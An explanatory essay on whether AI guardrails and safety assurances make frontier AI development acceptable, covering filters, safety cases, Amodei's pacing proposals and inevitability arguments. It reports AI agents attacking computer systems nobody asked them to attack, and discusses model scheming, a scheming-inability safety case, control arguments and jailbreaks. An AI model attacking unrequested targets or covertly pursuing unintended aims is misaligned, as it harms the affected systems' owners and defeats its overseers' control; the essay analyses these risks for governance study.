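# AI guardrails and public acceptance: whether safety assurances legitimise continued development

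## Guardrails, legitimacy and the terms of the dispute

In debates about artificial intelligence, a guardrail is any measure that its proponents say keeps an AI system within acceptable bounds. The word covers filters that block a chatbot's replies, company promises to test models before release, and acts of parliament. AI companies and many governments hold that advanced AI is acceptable as long as it has guardrails, and they often add that somebody will build it anyway. Critics answer that this argument can make continued development look legitimate when the guardrails do not justify it.

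The dispute is mostly about developing and deploying frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Deploying a model means making it available for use. The critics disagree about a great deal, with some worried about corporate power and discrimination today and others about a future catastrophe, but they are all suspicious of how safety assurances affect public acceptance. That suspicion depends on the meanings of "guardrail", "safe" and "legitimate", which are all ambiguous.

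### What people call a guardrail

Engineers use "guardrail" for several techniques. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) sorts them by where the control sits. During training, developers can reward the model for replies that human raters prefer, or have it criticise and revise its own answers against a written set of principles. When the model is in use, a prompt can instruct it how to behave, or software can restrict which words it can produce next. Outside the model, a separate classifier can read the user's message, the model's reply or both, and block anything in a listed category such as hate speech or self-harm. When a model acts through other software, a monitor can check each action before it happens. The paper finds that, on the whole, these methods lower risk without guaranteeing behaviour.

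The word has since spread to law. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, observe that politicians, analysts and campaigners now use it for almost any proposal to govern AI. Their examples of legal guardrails include Italy's initial ban on ChatGPT and the European Union's rules on the statistical properties of training data. *The Moral Check* (2026), which draws on 130 studies, likewise groups voluntary company codes, technical standards, statutes, training methods and filters together. Company policies fall somewhere between filters and statutes, and include safety frameworks, in which a developer publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

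The various things called guardrails have little in common beyond the name. A company can loosen a filter overnight without outsiders noticing, but changing a statute takes a public vote. Someone told that a product "has strong guardrails" does not learn which kind it has.

Even a filter that works perfectly may do little to settle whether a chatbot is safe. Suppose a bank puts a chatbot on its website behind a filter for threats, slurs and instructions for crime. A customer asks whether to move her pension into a particular fund, and the chatbot gives her fluent, polite and wrong advice. The filter has worked correctly, since the reply contains nothing on its list, but the customer loses money. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, by Burt, Maietta and Posniewski, gives plausible but inaccurate medical and financial guidance as a typical case that triggers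 no filter. All three work for Luminos.AI, which has a commercial interest in selling something beyond filters, but the point does not depend on trusting them.

A filter can also fail to enforce its own list of forbidden outputs, and for some lists no engineering can fix this. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If a model can produce any finite string of text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some algorithm can always determine in finite time whether a given output breaks it. If such an algorithm exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can determine whether a string breaks the policy by running the model on each combination of prompt and random seed in turn until it produces the string,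 then checking whether the guard blocks it. The search always ends because the model can produce any finite string, and the answer is always right because the guard is exact, so the policy is decidable.

A list of banned phrases passes this test, but a rule against false statements of arithmetic fails it, as does a rule against programs that would do a specified harm when run. When a rule fails, any guard that stops every forbidden output also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. This result puts no lower bound on how often a guard errs in ordinary use, and an exact guard exists in principle once outputs have a maximum length. Amer and colleagues rule out a general promise of perfection, but they state outright that they have not shown guardrails to be ineffective.

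### The trouble with the metaphor

The University of York asked in *New white paper* (2024), its announcement of *AI Guardrails: concepts, models and methods*, whether guardrails are an over-simplistic way to think about controlling AI's risks. The white paper, by John McDermid and colleagues, looks to safety engineering for more specific and detailed strategies, especially for general-purpose AI. A hierarchy of controls and layers of protection, both ideas from safety engineering, show what such strategies can look like.

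A hierarchy of controls ranks the ways of dealing with a hazard by how well they generally work. The classic version comes from workplace safety. NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, has five steps, which an employer should follow from top to bottom. Each has a rough counterpart in AI:

1. Elimination removes the hazard at its source. A factory stops using a toxic chemical; a developer decides not to build a model with some dangerous capability.
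2. Substitution puts something less dangerous in its place, such as a milder solvent, or a narrow model that only sorts invoices where a general-purpose one would have done the job.
3. Engineering controls leave the hazard where it is and separate people from it. A cage around a machine does this, and so does a filter on a model's outputs.
4. Administrative controls change how people work, through training, rotas and permits. Usage policies and human review belong here.
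5. Protective equipment shields the exposed person when everything above has left some danger over. The nearest thing in AI may be the line under a chatbot's answer that tells the user to check it.

Most AI guardrails belong to the third and fourth steps of the workplace hierarchy of controls, which begins by asking whether the hazard has to be there at all. Starting at the third step is natural for engineers whose task is to control the risk of a system that someone has decided to build. Many critics, however, want to discuss the decision to build it.

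Layers of protection are barriers in series, so that one can stop what another misses. If a filter lets through a tenth of harmful replies, and a second filter with unrelated weaknesses also lets through a tenth, about one harmful reply in a hundred gets past both. If the two filters miss the same harmful replies, perhaps because their makers trained them on the same examples, the second adds almost nothing, so the number of guardrails is a poor measure of protection.

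Coglianese and Crum object to the metaphor for a different reason. They think guardrails, in the sense of fixed legal rules, are too rigid for a technology with so many uses. They prefer "leashes", rules that require a firm to manage its own risks and keep people watching at every stage. In *Do we need to stop talking about 'AI guardrails'?*, a staff debate that the agency dxw published, critics complained instead that AI guardrails are too soft, since some are only instructions in a prompt, which the model may or may not follow. Defenders of the term replied that motorway barriers also corrode and fail, and that the term is too well established to replace. They are probably right about the second point. But both sets of critics noticed that "guardrail" suggests a barrier that holds while nobody attends to it.

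### How far "safety" has stretched

These measures are supposed to make AI safe, but the word "safe" is itself problematic. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) starts from a common definition in safety science, under which a system is safe if it is free from unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. There is no universal standard for how much risk is acceptable, and people decide this for each industry and use, partly through a value judgement.

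By the definition just given, calling an AI system safe already means that someone has judged its remaining risk acceptable. The argument that AI is acceptable because it is safe is therefore no stronger than that judgement, and a listener needs to know who made the judgement and on whose behalf.

Meanwhile, the range of harms covered by "safety" has grown. The psychologist Nick Haslam calls the gradual widening of ideas about harm "concept creep". It can be horizontal, extending to new kinds of case, or vertical, extending to milder ones. Fearnley and Habli find both in AI. Horizontally, "safety" now includes systemic injustice, such as biased hiring software, and existential risk, such as the loss of human control over a superintelligent machine. Vertically, it now covers low mood, loneliness and compulsive use of an app as well as death and trauma. The discussion paper for the 2023 AI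 Safety Summit, a meeting of governments and companies in Britain, included bias and disruption to labour markets among the relevant harms, alongside misuse and loss of control. The philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the summit's declaration stretched the concept of safety to "pretty much all values under the sun".

Fearnley and Habli decline to judge whether the widening is progress. They say it has led to fuller assessments of risk and pushed developers to specify which harms they mean. They also warn that a loose concept can help people present gains in a model's general ability as gains in safety, one form of what critics call safety-washing. The main difficulty for public assurances is that a true claim can reassure people about a risk it doesn't address. If a company truthfully reports that its new model is safer, meaning that it gives fewer abusive replies, the report can comfort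 a reader who worries about losing control of such machines.

### Accepted, and deserving to be accepted

Such comfort might amount to what sociologists of organisations call legitimacy. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) gives a widely quoted definition of it as "a generalized perception or assumption" that what an organisation does is "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of the society around it. Suchman later advised dropping "desirable", which invites confusion with status and reputation. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a survey of the field that he co-wrote, defines legitimacy as perceived appropriateness.

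Legitimacy in this sense is perceived, so it depends on what people believe, whether their grounds are good or bad. Suchman distinguishes three bases for it. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest, as when a programmer approves of an AI company because its product saves her an hour a day. Moral legitimacy rests on a judgement that the conduct is right, and assurances about guardrails appeal mainly to this judgement. Cognitive legitimacy comes from being easy to understand and so taken for granted that people stop picturing alternatives. If people believe that somebody will build advanced AI whatever anyone decides, that belief gives its development cognitive legitimacy.

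Deephouse and colleagues draw two distinctions that are useful for AI. The first is between organisations that people accept without thinking and those they have examined and found proper; an organisation may also be under debate, or illegitimate. Customers may accept a food company without thinking about it, while inspectors examine it every year. The second distinction, taken from Hirsch and Andrews, is between two kinds of challenge. In a performance challenge, critics allege that an organisation is failing at its job; in a value challenge, they question whether it should be doing that job at all. Telling an AI company "your filter leaks" is a performance challenge, and telling it "you should not be building this" is a value challenge. Critics of safety framing, the habit of presenting AI mainly as something to be made safe, complain largely that it turns value challenges into performance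 challenges.

The discussion so far concerns organisations, while the public argument is often about a technology, but the two are related. Energy researchers Scheer and Sonnberger argue that when people accept or reject a technology, they are really responding to the actors who design, run and govern it.

Public acceptance of a technology does not establish that it is ethically acceptable. In *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability*, Taebi (2016) considers nuclear waste repositories shared by several countries. A survey might show that a town agrees to host one, but the risk also falls on people across borders and on future generations, whom no survey reaches. Taebi also argues that ethical analysis alone is incomplete, since it usually leaves out what the people affected think. Similarly, a poll may find that most people trust an AI company without showing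 that they should, and critics who are convinced they should not still need to ask them what they think.

### Four claims that can come apart

The critique runs several propositions together, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for the rest. Stated separately, they are:

1. Safety assurances raise people's acceptance of AI, or of the companies that make it.
2. They raise it further than the protections warrant.
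3. The extra acceptance prolongs or widens development and deployment.
4. Without the assurances, there would have been less of both.

Surveys and experiments can test whether assurances raise acceptance by showing an assurance to one group of people, withholding it from another, and comparing their responses. An assurance might not raise acceptance, because it could leave opinion unchanged or alert people to a danger they had not thought about. If acceptance does rise, that alone is not a reason to object. Passengers board aircraft more readily because regulators certify the planes, and few people think they are being fooled.

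To show that the public accepts AI development more readily than the protections justify, a critic needs a way to assess those protections. Amer and colleagues offer a start. They would ask exactly what an assurance covers, and whether it is backed by a proof, a measured rate of reliability or only an expectation. They would also ask what harm the restriction could do by withholding useful information, and who has the authority to question or suspend the system. An assurance that does badly on these points warrants little confidence, but to show that the public has too much confidence in it, someone still has to measure that confidence.

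Any claim that public opinion affects AI development has to explain how. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler et al., 2026) notes that scholars use legitimacy to explain how organisations secure the support and resources they need to grow. For an AI company, those resources might be customers, recruits, capital, building permits or the absence of a restrictive law. But a company whose investors care little about public opinion could keep building despite widespread distrust.

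The hardest claim to establish is that there would have been less AI without the assurances. Public acceptance may have made it easier to build a data centre that military demand or commercial rivalry would have produced anyway. Testing the claim requires a comparison with places, periods or industries where the assurances were missing, and good comparisons are scarce. A critic who cannot establish it may still have shown that companies misled people, which is a serious charge but a different one from keeping AI development going.

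None of the four propositions concerns motive. An engineer can build a filter in good faith, a press officer can describe it accurately, and readers can still come away believing that somebody has dealt with the risks of AI in general. The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan described a similar effect in 1977, in a passage that Deephouse and colleagues quote. They wrote that adopting the forms society expects gives an organisation an account of itself that "protects the organization from having its conduct questioned". This can happen without anyone inside intending it, so a company cannot answer the critique by showing that it is sincere. Nor would a leaked memo in which an executive mocked his own safety team establish any of the four claims. Some critics do allege intent, notably those who speak of ethics washing, the adoption of ethical principles to ward off binding rules, and that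 allegation needs its own evidence.

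## The case that guardrails make advanced AI acceptable

People who defend the development of advanced AI rarely claim that it is harmless. They say that society already lives with dangerous technologies that do a great deal of good, and that it should treat AI in the same way. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has made this case in a series of long essays. At its strongest, it goes like this:

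1. Advanced AI will bring very large benefits.
2. Careful design, testing and oversight can reduce its risks to a tolerable level.
3. Society accepts aircraft, cars and medicines on those terms. All of them can kill, and the law permits them once they meet a standard of safety.
4. AI is like them in the respects that matter.
5. Society should therefore accept advanced AI, on condition that its protections are adequate.

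Someone can accept this argument and still oppose every model now on sale because they think its protections are inadequate. The argument supports the claim that AI would be acceptable with adequate guardrails, which is easy to confuse with the claim that AI is acceptable because it has guardrails. Jaipragas (2026) writes in *A normie's guide to understanding the global AI safety debate* that sensible guard rails can reassure ordinary citizens that AI will not run unchecked. Under the argument above, guardrails should reassure people only if they work well enough.

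Amodei bases his case for AI's benefits mainly on medicine. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He thinks the right choices can make AI's risks very small, though never zero, and rejects the idea that building it is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them. Whether people lose control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well researchers can see what it is doing inside, and whether anyone holds it back when something looks wrong.

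The writer Zvi Mowshowitz calls this the "operational excellence" theory. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he concedes that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, leaving aside economic and social effects. But he complains that Amodei asserts the same of future systems without arguing for it. Much of the disagreement is about whether safeguards will work as well on future systems, because good practice with models that people can still supervise is weak evidence about models more capable than their supervisors.

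Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, makes the comparison with other industries most clearly, likening AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. He wants a regulator modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. But he writes that the most powerful systems may come to look more like weaponisable nuclear materials, perhaps relatively soon, and would then need stricter rules.

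The comparison with aviation has other weaknesses. Aviation regulators have learned from decades of crashes, each of which killed a limited number of people, most of whom had chosen to fly. An aircraft that is still being designed also endangers nobody, whereas a frontier model can do harm before its release, while its developer is using it internally. Amodei seems to have come to accept this last point. In June he asked for a power to block release, and by November he wanted regulators to be able to block training as well.

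### How a safety case works

To judge whether a risk is tolerable, somebody has to work out how large it is. Nuclear and aviation companies do this with a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). A safety case assesses one system, whereas a company's safety framework covers how the whole organisation manages risk (Buhl et al., *Safety cases for frontier AI*, 2024). A safety case can also be useful after release. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of somebody posting a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, on social media. The company's response team can check whether the safety case already allowed for it and decide whether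 the safeguards need improving.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safety Cases* how a developer could build a safety case for advanced AI. The developer first describes exactly what it wants to deploy, including the software and staff around the model. It then breaks the claim that the deployment will not cause a catastrophe into specific outcomes to rule out, such as the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) leaving the company's servers. It justifies its assumptions about the setting, such as the assumption that customers will obey the terms of service. Finally, it divides the deployment into parts and argues that no part is likely to cause any of those outcomes, alone or in combination with the others.

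Four kinds of argument are available for this. Suppose the worry is that a model could help somebody make a biological weapon:

- **Inability:** the model could not give enough help even with every restriction removed.
- **Control:** it could, but filters and monitoring prevent it.
- **Trustworthiness:** it could do the harm, but it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
- **Deference:** the system is too complex for people to assess, so they rely on another AI whose judgement is at least as credible as that of human experts.

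Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move down this list as models become more capable. They rated sixteen example arguments for practicality, strength and usefulness with very powerful systems, and none fully met all three criteria.

Even the argument that a model is unable to cause a harm depends heavily on judgement. A red team, whose job is to attack the system, lists the ways a model could cause the harm, then designs test tasks that any model capable of it should be able to do. Engineers train the model on those tasks. If it still fails, the developer concludes that it could not cause the harm. Engineers testing whether a bridge can withstand a river don't face an opponent, but AI developers must plan for people who will look for gaps in their reasoning. Their conclusion is safe only if the red team is nearly as inventive as those people, which Clymer and colleagues say could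 be difficult to justify.

A developer can also put a number on the risk that remains. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during one deployment window, the period for which a safety case is valid. Catastrophe here means something like thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, and they recommend lower limits for worse outcomes. How tolerable a 0.1% risk is depends on how many times it is taken. If a hundred deployments each carried an independent 0.1% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%.

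Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro that addresses scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. The company argued that a model would need both basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm this way, and that Gemini lacked at least one of these in tests. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, spent about four person-months checking the argument. They praised it as unusually explicit, but found that DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and they could not tell whether the case had played any part in the decision to deploy the model.

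They also rejected one of its premises, that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and nobody involved needed stealth. The reviewers' most general worry was that the argument may not hold for later models. Situational awareness and some of the abilities behind stealth make a model more useful, so DeepMind will be trying to give later models the abilities whose absence made this one safe.

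### Objections to safety cases for AI

Safety engineers object to the way AI developers have borrowed the safety case. Feakins and colleagues write that in other industries, work on a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of use. Frontier AI developers mostly start with a finished model and argue that it is safe to deploy because tests have found nothing wrong. Aerospace engineers trust an engine because of the decisions they made while designing it, and testing is only part of their argument. A safety case that lacks this record of design decisions can turn into what the field calls "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision. Feakins and colleagues want to repair the AI version, and they sketch one that covers development, deployment and the period afterwards.

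Ryan Greenblatt raises a different objection in Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*. He argues that writing a safety case puts researchers in the mindset of defending a model, and that a company unable to write a good one would very likely carry on anyway. He would prefer companies to publish risk reports, which set out the strongest evidence for and against danger.

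Greenblatt also raises a good objection to his own proposal. Evidence about AI risk will probably be scarce, and companies can avoid looking for more. Developers who had to prove safety should not go ahead with so little evidence, but those who only had to report known dangers could treat the lack of evidence as permission. He agrees that the burden of proof belongs with developers, but doubts that a missing or weak safety case would alarm anyone enough to make them act. *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of expert opinion, includes the more hopeful view that safety cases will help researchers, engineers and policymakers work together.

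The comparison with aircraft depends on who bears the burden of proof. A manufacturer must show that a new aeroplane is safe before it can carry paying passengers. If AI companies may release models merely because nobody has shown that they are dangerous, society is not accepting AI on the terms it sets for aviation.

### Gradual release and the race to the top

Defenders also argue that protections will become adequate over time if companies release AI gradually. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, made this case in his February 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He argued that releasing a series of steadily stronger models lets people and institutions see what each one does, and adjust the economy and the law while mistakes still do fairly little harm.

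Amodei makes a similar argument about regulation in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take, so detailed laws might have imposed pointless duties and missed the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests, hoping the evidence would later allow more precise rules. He mentions the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Gradual release could soften that dilemma because weak models reveal some effects early.

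Releasing models so that society can adapt to them works only if institutions adapt at least as fast as the models improve, and Amodei's own account gives reason for doubt. He says that Congress can take several years to act, and that in the same time AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". The public also learns only about the models that companies release, so if companies keep their strongest models internal, outsiders are adapting to older technology.

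The other argument is the race to the top, Amodei's name for Anthropic's strategy of competing at the frontier so that its safety practices spread to rivals. Rivals can adopt the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its public analyses of risk can improve oversight. Amodei also asks candidates who accept a job because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have the same effect. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

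The mechanism is plausible, but it rewards practices that outsiders can see, and a rival can publish a safety case much more easily than it can write a sound one. Amodei acknowledges that a company at the front has more influence over its rivals but also speeds them up. Mowshowitz concludes that Anthropic is running two races, one towards safer practice and one towards superintelligence, and drawing its rivals into both. He thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the safety gains justify the acceleration.

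Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or some of its lead for its mission, and that its record supports the strategy. Those sacrifices are evidence that the company is sincere, but they do not show whether its rivals have gained more in safety than in speed.

### *We Must Pace the Frontier*

In September 2026 Amodei decided that building AI carefully was no longer enough. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* calls on companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

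The first is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Amodei writes that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it does more of the work of building its successors. Unchecked, this process could move faster than people's ability to understand and control the systems it produces.

The second is the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He doesn't treat the incident as one company's failure, since similar but less severe incidents have happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

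His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this without waiting for others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
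3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Amodei states that pacing would allow model training and technical progress to continue. Companies would take adequate time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. This adds a rule about timing to the case for conditional acceptance, because companies would have to delay advances in capabilities when protections fall behind.

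He still thinks that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause. He asked then how anyone would use the extra time. The models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so using them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models, however, misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. He believes researchers could greatly reduce the danger if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability.

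This is a good answer to people who wanted a pause purely for laboratory research, but a weaker one to those who wanted to give governments time. Legislators could have spent 2023 and 2024 setting up a regulator and training its staff, even without knowing exactly which dangers it would face. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing development now.

### The November sequel

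The second essay appeared on November 30, 2026, and proposes laws for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises its five principles:

- **Risk assessment:** companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or use one internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing:** the government or licensed outsiders test models, with the power to block both release and internal training.
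- **Embedded evaluators:** the law requires the access that Anthropic has offered voluntarily.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** a company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
- **Pacing:** above certain levels of capability, companies may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

Amodei also announced steps Anthropic would take without a law requiring them. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, though safety work can continue. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. It is moving more than a hundred technical staff into safety and security, and has paused general release of new frontier models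 until its filters against misuse improve. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

The essay suggests an initial legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, several times as long as the one Anthropic has adopted for itself. Amodei said that the company may lengthen its wait, and that even a short one stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor (BNN Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, 2026).

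### Two readings of the essays

Supporters see these essays as evidence against the view that talk of safety keeps AI development going. In them, the head of a leading company uses safety to argue for slower development. He has asked for laws that could stop his own products, and has accepted a delay of at least six weeks even though the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also opposes using federal law to stop states from going further or to weaken companies' liability for harm. Parekh writes that the November essay moves from words to actions "with real costs attached". Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, adds that the leaders giving these warnings were already giving them before they had AI companies.

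Critics think the essays make continued building look responsible with little sacrifice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes Amodei is sincere but observes that he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. Karpf thinks the September proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company can revise them when they get in its way. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that an expensive race to build the largest models may not be the best sales pitch.

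Others object to the amount of slowing. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that nobody could stop AI after six more generations of models. On that assumption, he calculates that the 14-day waits would delay that point by a total of 84 days.

Karpf also says nobody can read the September essay neutrally, because people who trust Amodei will find it responsible and people who do not will find it self-serving. Several facts fit both readings. Parekh reports that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Microsoft endorsed pacing within hours, which could mean the alarm is real or the plan requires little of them. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the November announcement. Investors evidently did not regard the delay as ruinous, but one morning's trading does not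 show whether they valued the caution, the publicity or something else.

Anthropic's future conduct would be better evidence. Supporters would expect the company to lengthen its waiting period and extend the January delay when its safety work is unfinished, even if a rival is catching up, while sceptics would expect the measures to lapse once they become expensive.

Even a sincere and costly delay does not answer all of the critique. In November Amodei repeated that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first. The essays invite the public to discuss how fast to build AI and under what supervision, but they respond only briefly to the value challenge described earlier, which questions whether companies should build it at all.

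### What conditional acceptance requires

Conditional acceptance is justified only if the benefits have to come from the systems that carry the risk. If narrower or slower AI could produce most of the same cures, society could choose it instead. But people die waiting when treatments are delayed, and a fair comparison would count those deaths as well as the risk avoided.

Someone would also have to be able to measure the remaining danger. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in a blueprint for governing frontier AI relied on tools and expertise that do not yet exist, including methods for evaluating severe risks, measures of recursive self-improvement and loss of control, and a supply of certified assessors. It expected these to take several years to build. In its policy framework, Anthropic (2026) likewise called the evaluation and governance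 of frontier AI a young discipline.

The people exposed to the danger would need a say in how much of it is tolerable. Feakins and colleagues write that in safety engineering, this decision belongs to regulators and users as well as developers. DeepMind has said that society should decide which harms count as severe. But Barrett and colleagues needed a definition before they could review DeepMind's safety case, so they chose their own thresholds of more than $1 billion in losses, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

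Finally, a model that failed the test would have to stay off the market, and in some cases out of the laboratory. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed AI could be built safely. An aircraft manufacturer can make the same promise, but its regulator can ground the fleet without its consent. Amodei's proposed law would create a similar power over AI, but until a legislature passes such a law, the company decides when to stop.

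## The claim that advanced AI is inevitable

Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed anyone could build AI safely. An obvious reply is that somebody else would carry on. This inevitability claim holds that companies will build advanced AI whatever any one company or government decides. Amodei partly shares this outlook. In an essay he gave in advance to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he called the period ahead "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable".

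People who argue that advanced AI is inevitable often show that one company or government acting alone would fail to prevent it, and then speak as if nobody could succeed. It may be that no single company can prevent advanced AI, although all of them together could. Similarly, one driver who leaves a jammed motorway does not clear the jam, but it would clear if enough drivers left.

### Three versions of the claim

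One version of the claim is that nobody can contain the technology. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip company NVIDIA, told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that AI algorithms are widely published and that AI software can travel anywhere "at the press of a button". *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) quotes him as an example of the industry's language. Dally's point holds for models already released for download, since nobody can recall every copy. But the next frontier model does not exist yet, and training it will take huge numbers of specialised chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to such chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Some companies may get around these controls,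 but the US government would have little reason to impose them if it thought containment was hopeless.

Another version of the claim is that a company that stops developing AI only gives up its place to a rival, because its customers, investors and many of its engineers would go elsewhere. This is plausible while the leading American companies are only months apart. But even if a rival took its place, the company's decision to stop might still delay advanced AI.

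Applied to countries, the claim is that others will overtake any country that stops developing advanced AI. Donald Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", as ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. People with a commercial interest in AI have helped spread this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that Alexandr Wang, head of the AI data company Scale AI, ran the day after he attended Trump's inauguration. In it, Wang told the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang's interest in the race is a reason to check the claim before accepting it, though the race may still be real.

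Each version of the claim implies a different role for guardrails. If nobody can contain the technology, the law can govern only its uses. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, asked the Senate for rules on specific uses of AI, "not regulating the technology itself". If rivals will build whatever a careful company declines to build, the best hope is that careful companies remain in the lead. If another country will otherwise take the lead, guardrails must be light enough for the home country to stay ahead, and its government may decide that having any is too risky. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

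All of these arguments omit the decision to build. They skip the top two steps of the hierarchy of controls, elimination and substitution, and start with filters.

The inevitability claim also lowers the standard that guardrails have to meet. If AI is to be accepted on the same terms as aircraft, its guardrails must be good enough to make the risk tolerable. An aviation regulator would not certify an aeroplane just because a competitor's was more likely to crash. But once people assume that somebody will build the system anyway, the guardrails only have to be better than a rival's.

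### A game with two developers

Whether "they will do it anyway" is a good reason to take part depends on how dangerous taking part is. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, the AI Impacts researcher Katja Grace (2022) tests this reasoning with simple games.

Two developers, A and B, each own ten units of value and decide whether to spend one unit building a powerful AI. If only one builds, it takes everything the other owns. If both build, neither takes anything from the other. Grace then adds a chance that building the AI destroys everything both developers own, whether one or both build it. The table shows A's average result for three values of that chance.

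| | No chance of catastrophe | 50% chance | Certain catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only A builds | +9 | −1 | −11 |
| Only B builds | −10 | −10 | −10 |
| Both build | −1 | −6 | −11 |

When there is no chance of catastrophe, A does better by building, whether or not B builds. "They will do it anyway" is then a sound reason for A to take part. But B reasons the same way, so both build and each ends up with −1, when each would have had 0 if both had held back. Both would gain from an agreement not to build, but each would also gain by cheating on it, so the agreement needs inspectors.

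When catastrophe is certain, A should never build. If B builds, A has already lost everything, and building only costs it another unit.

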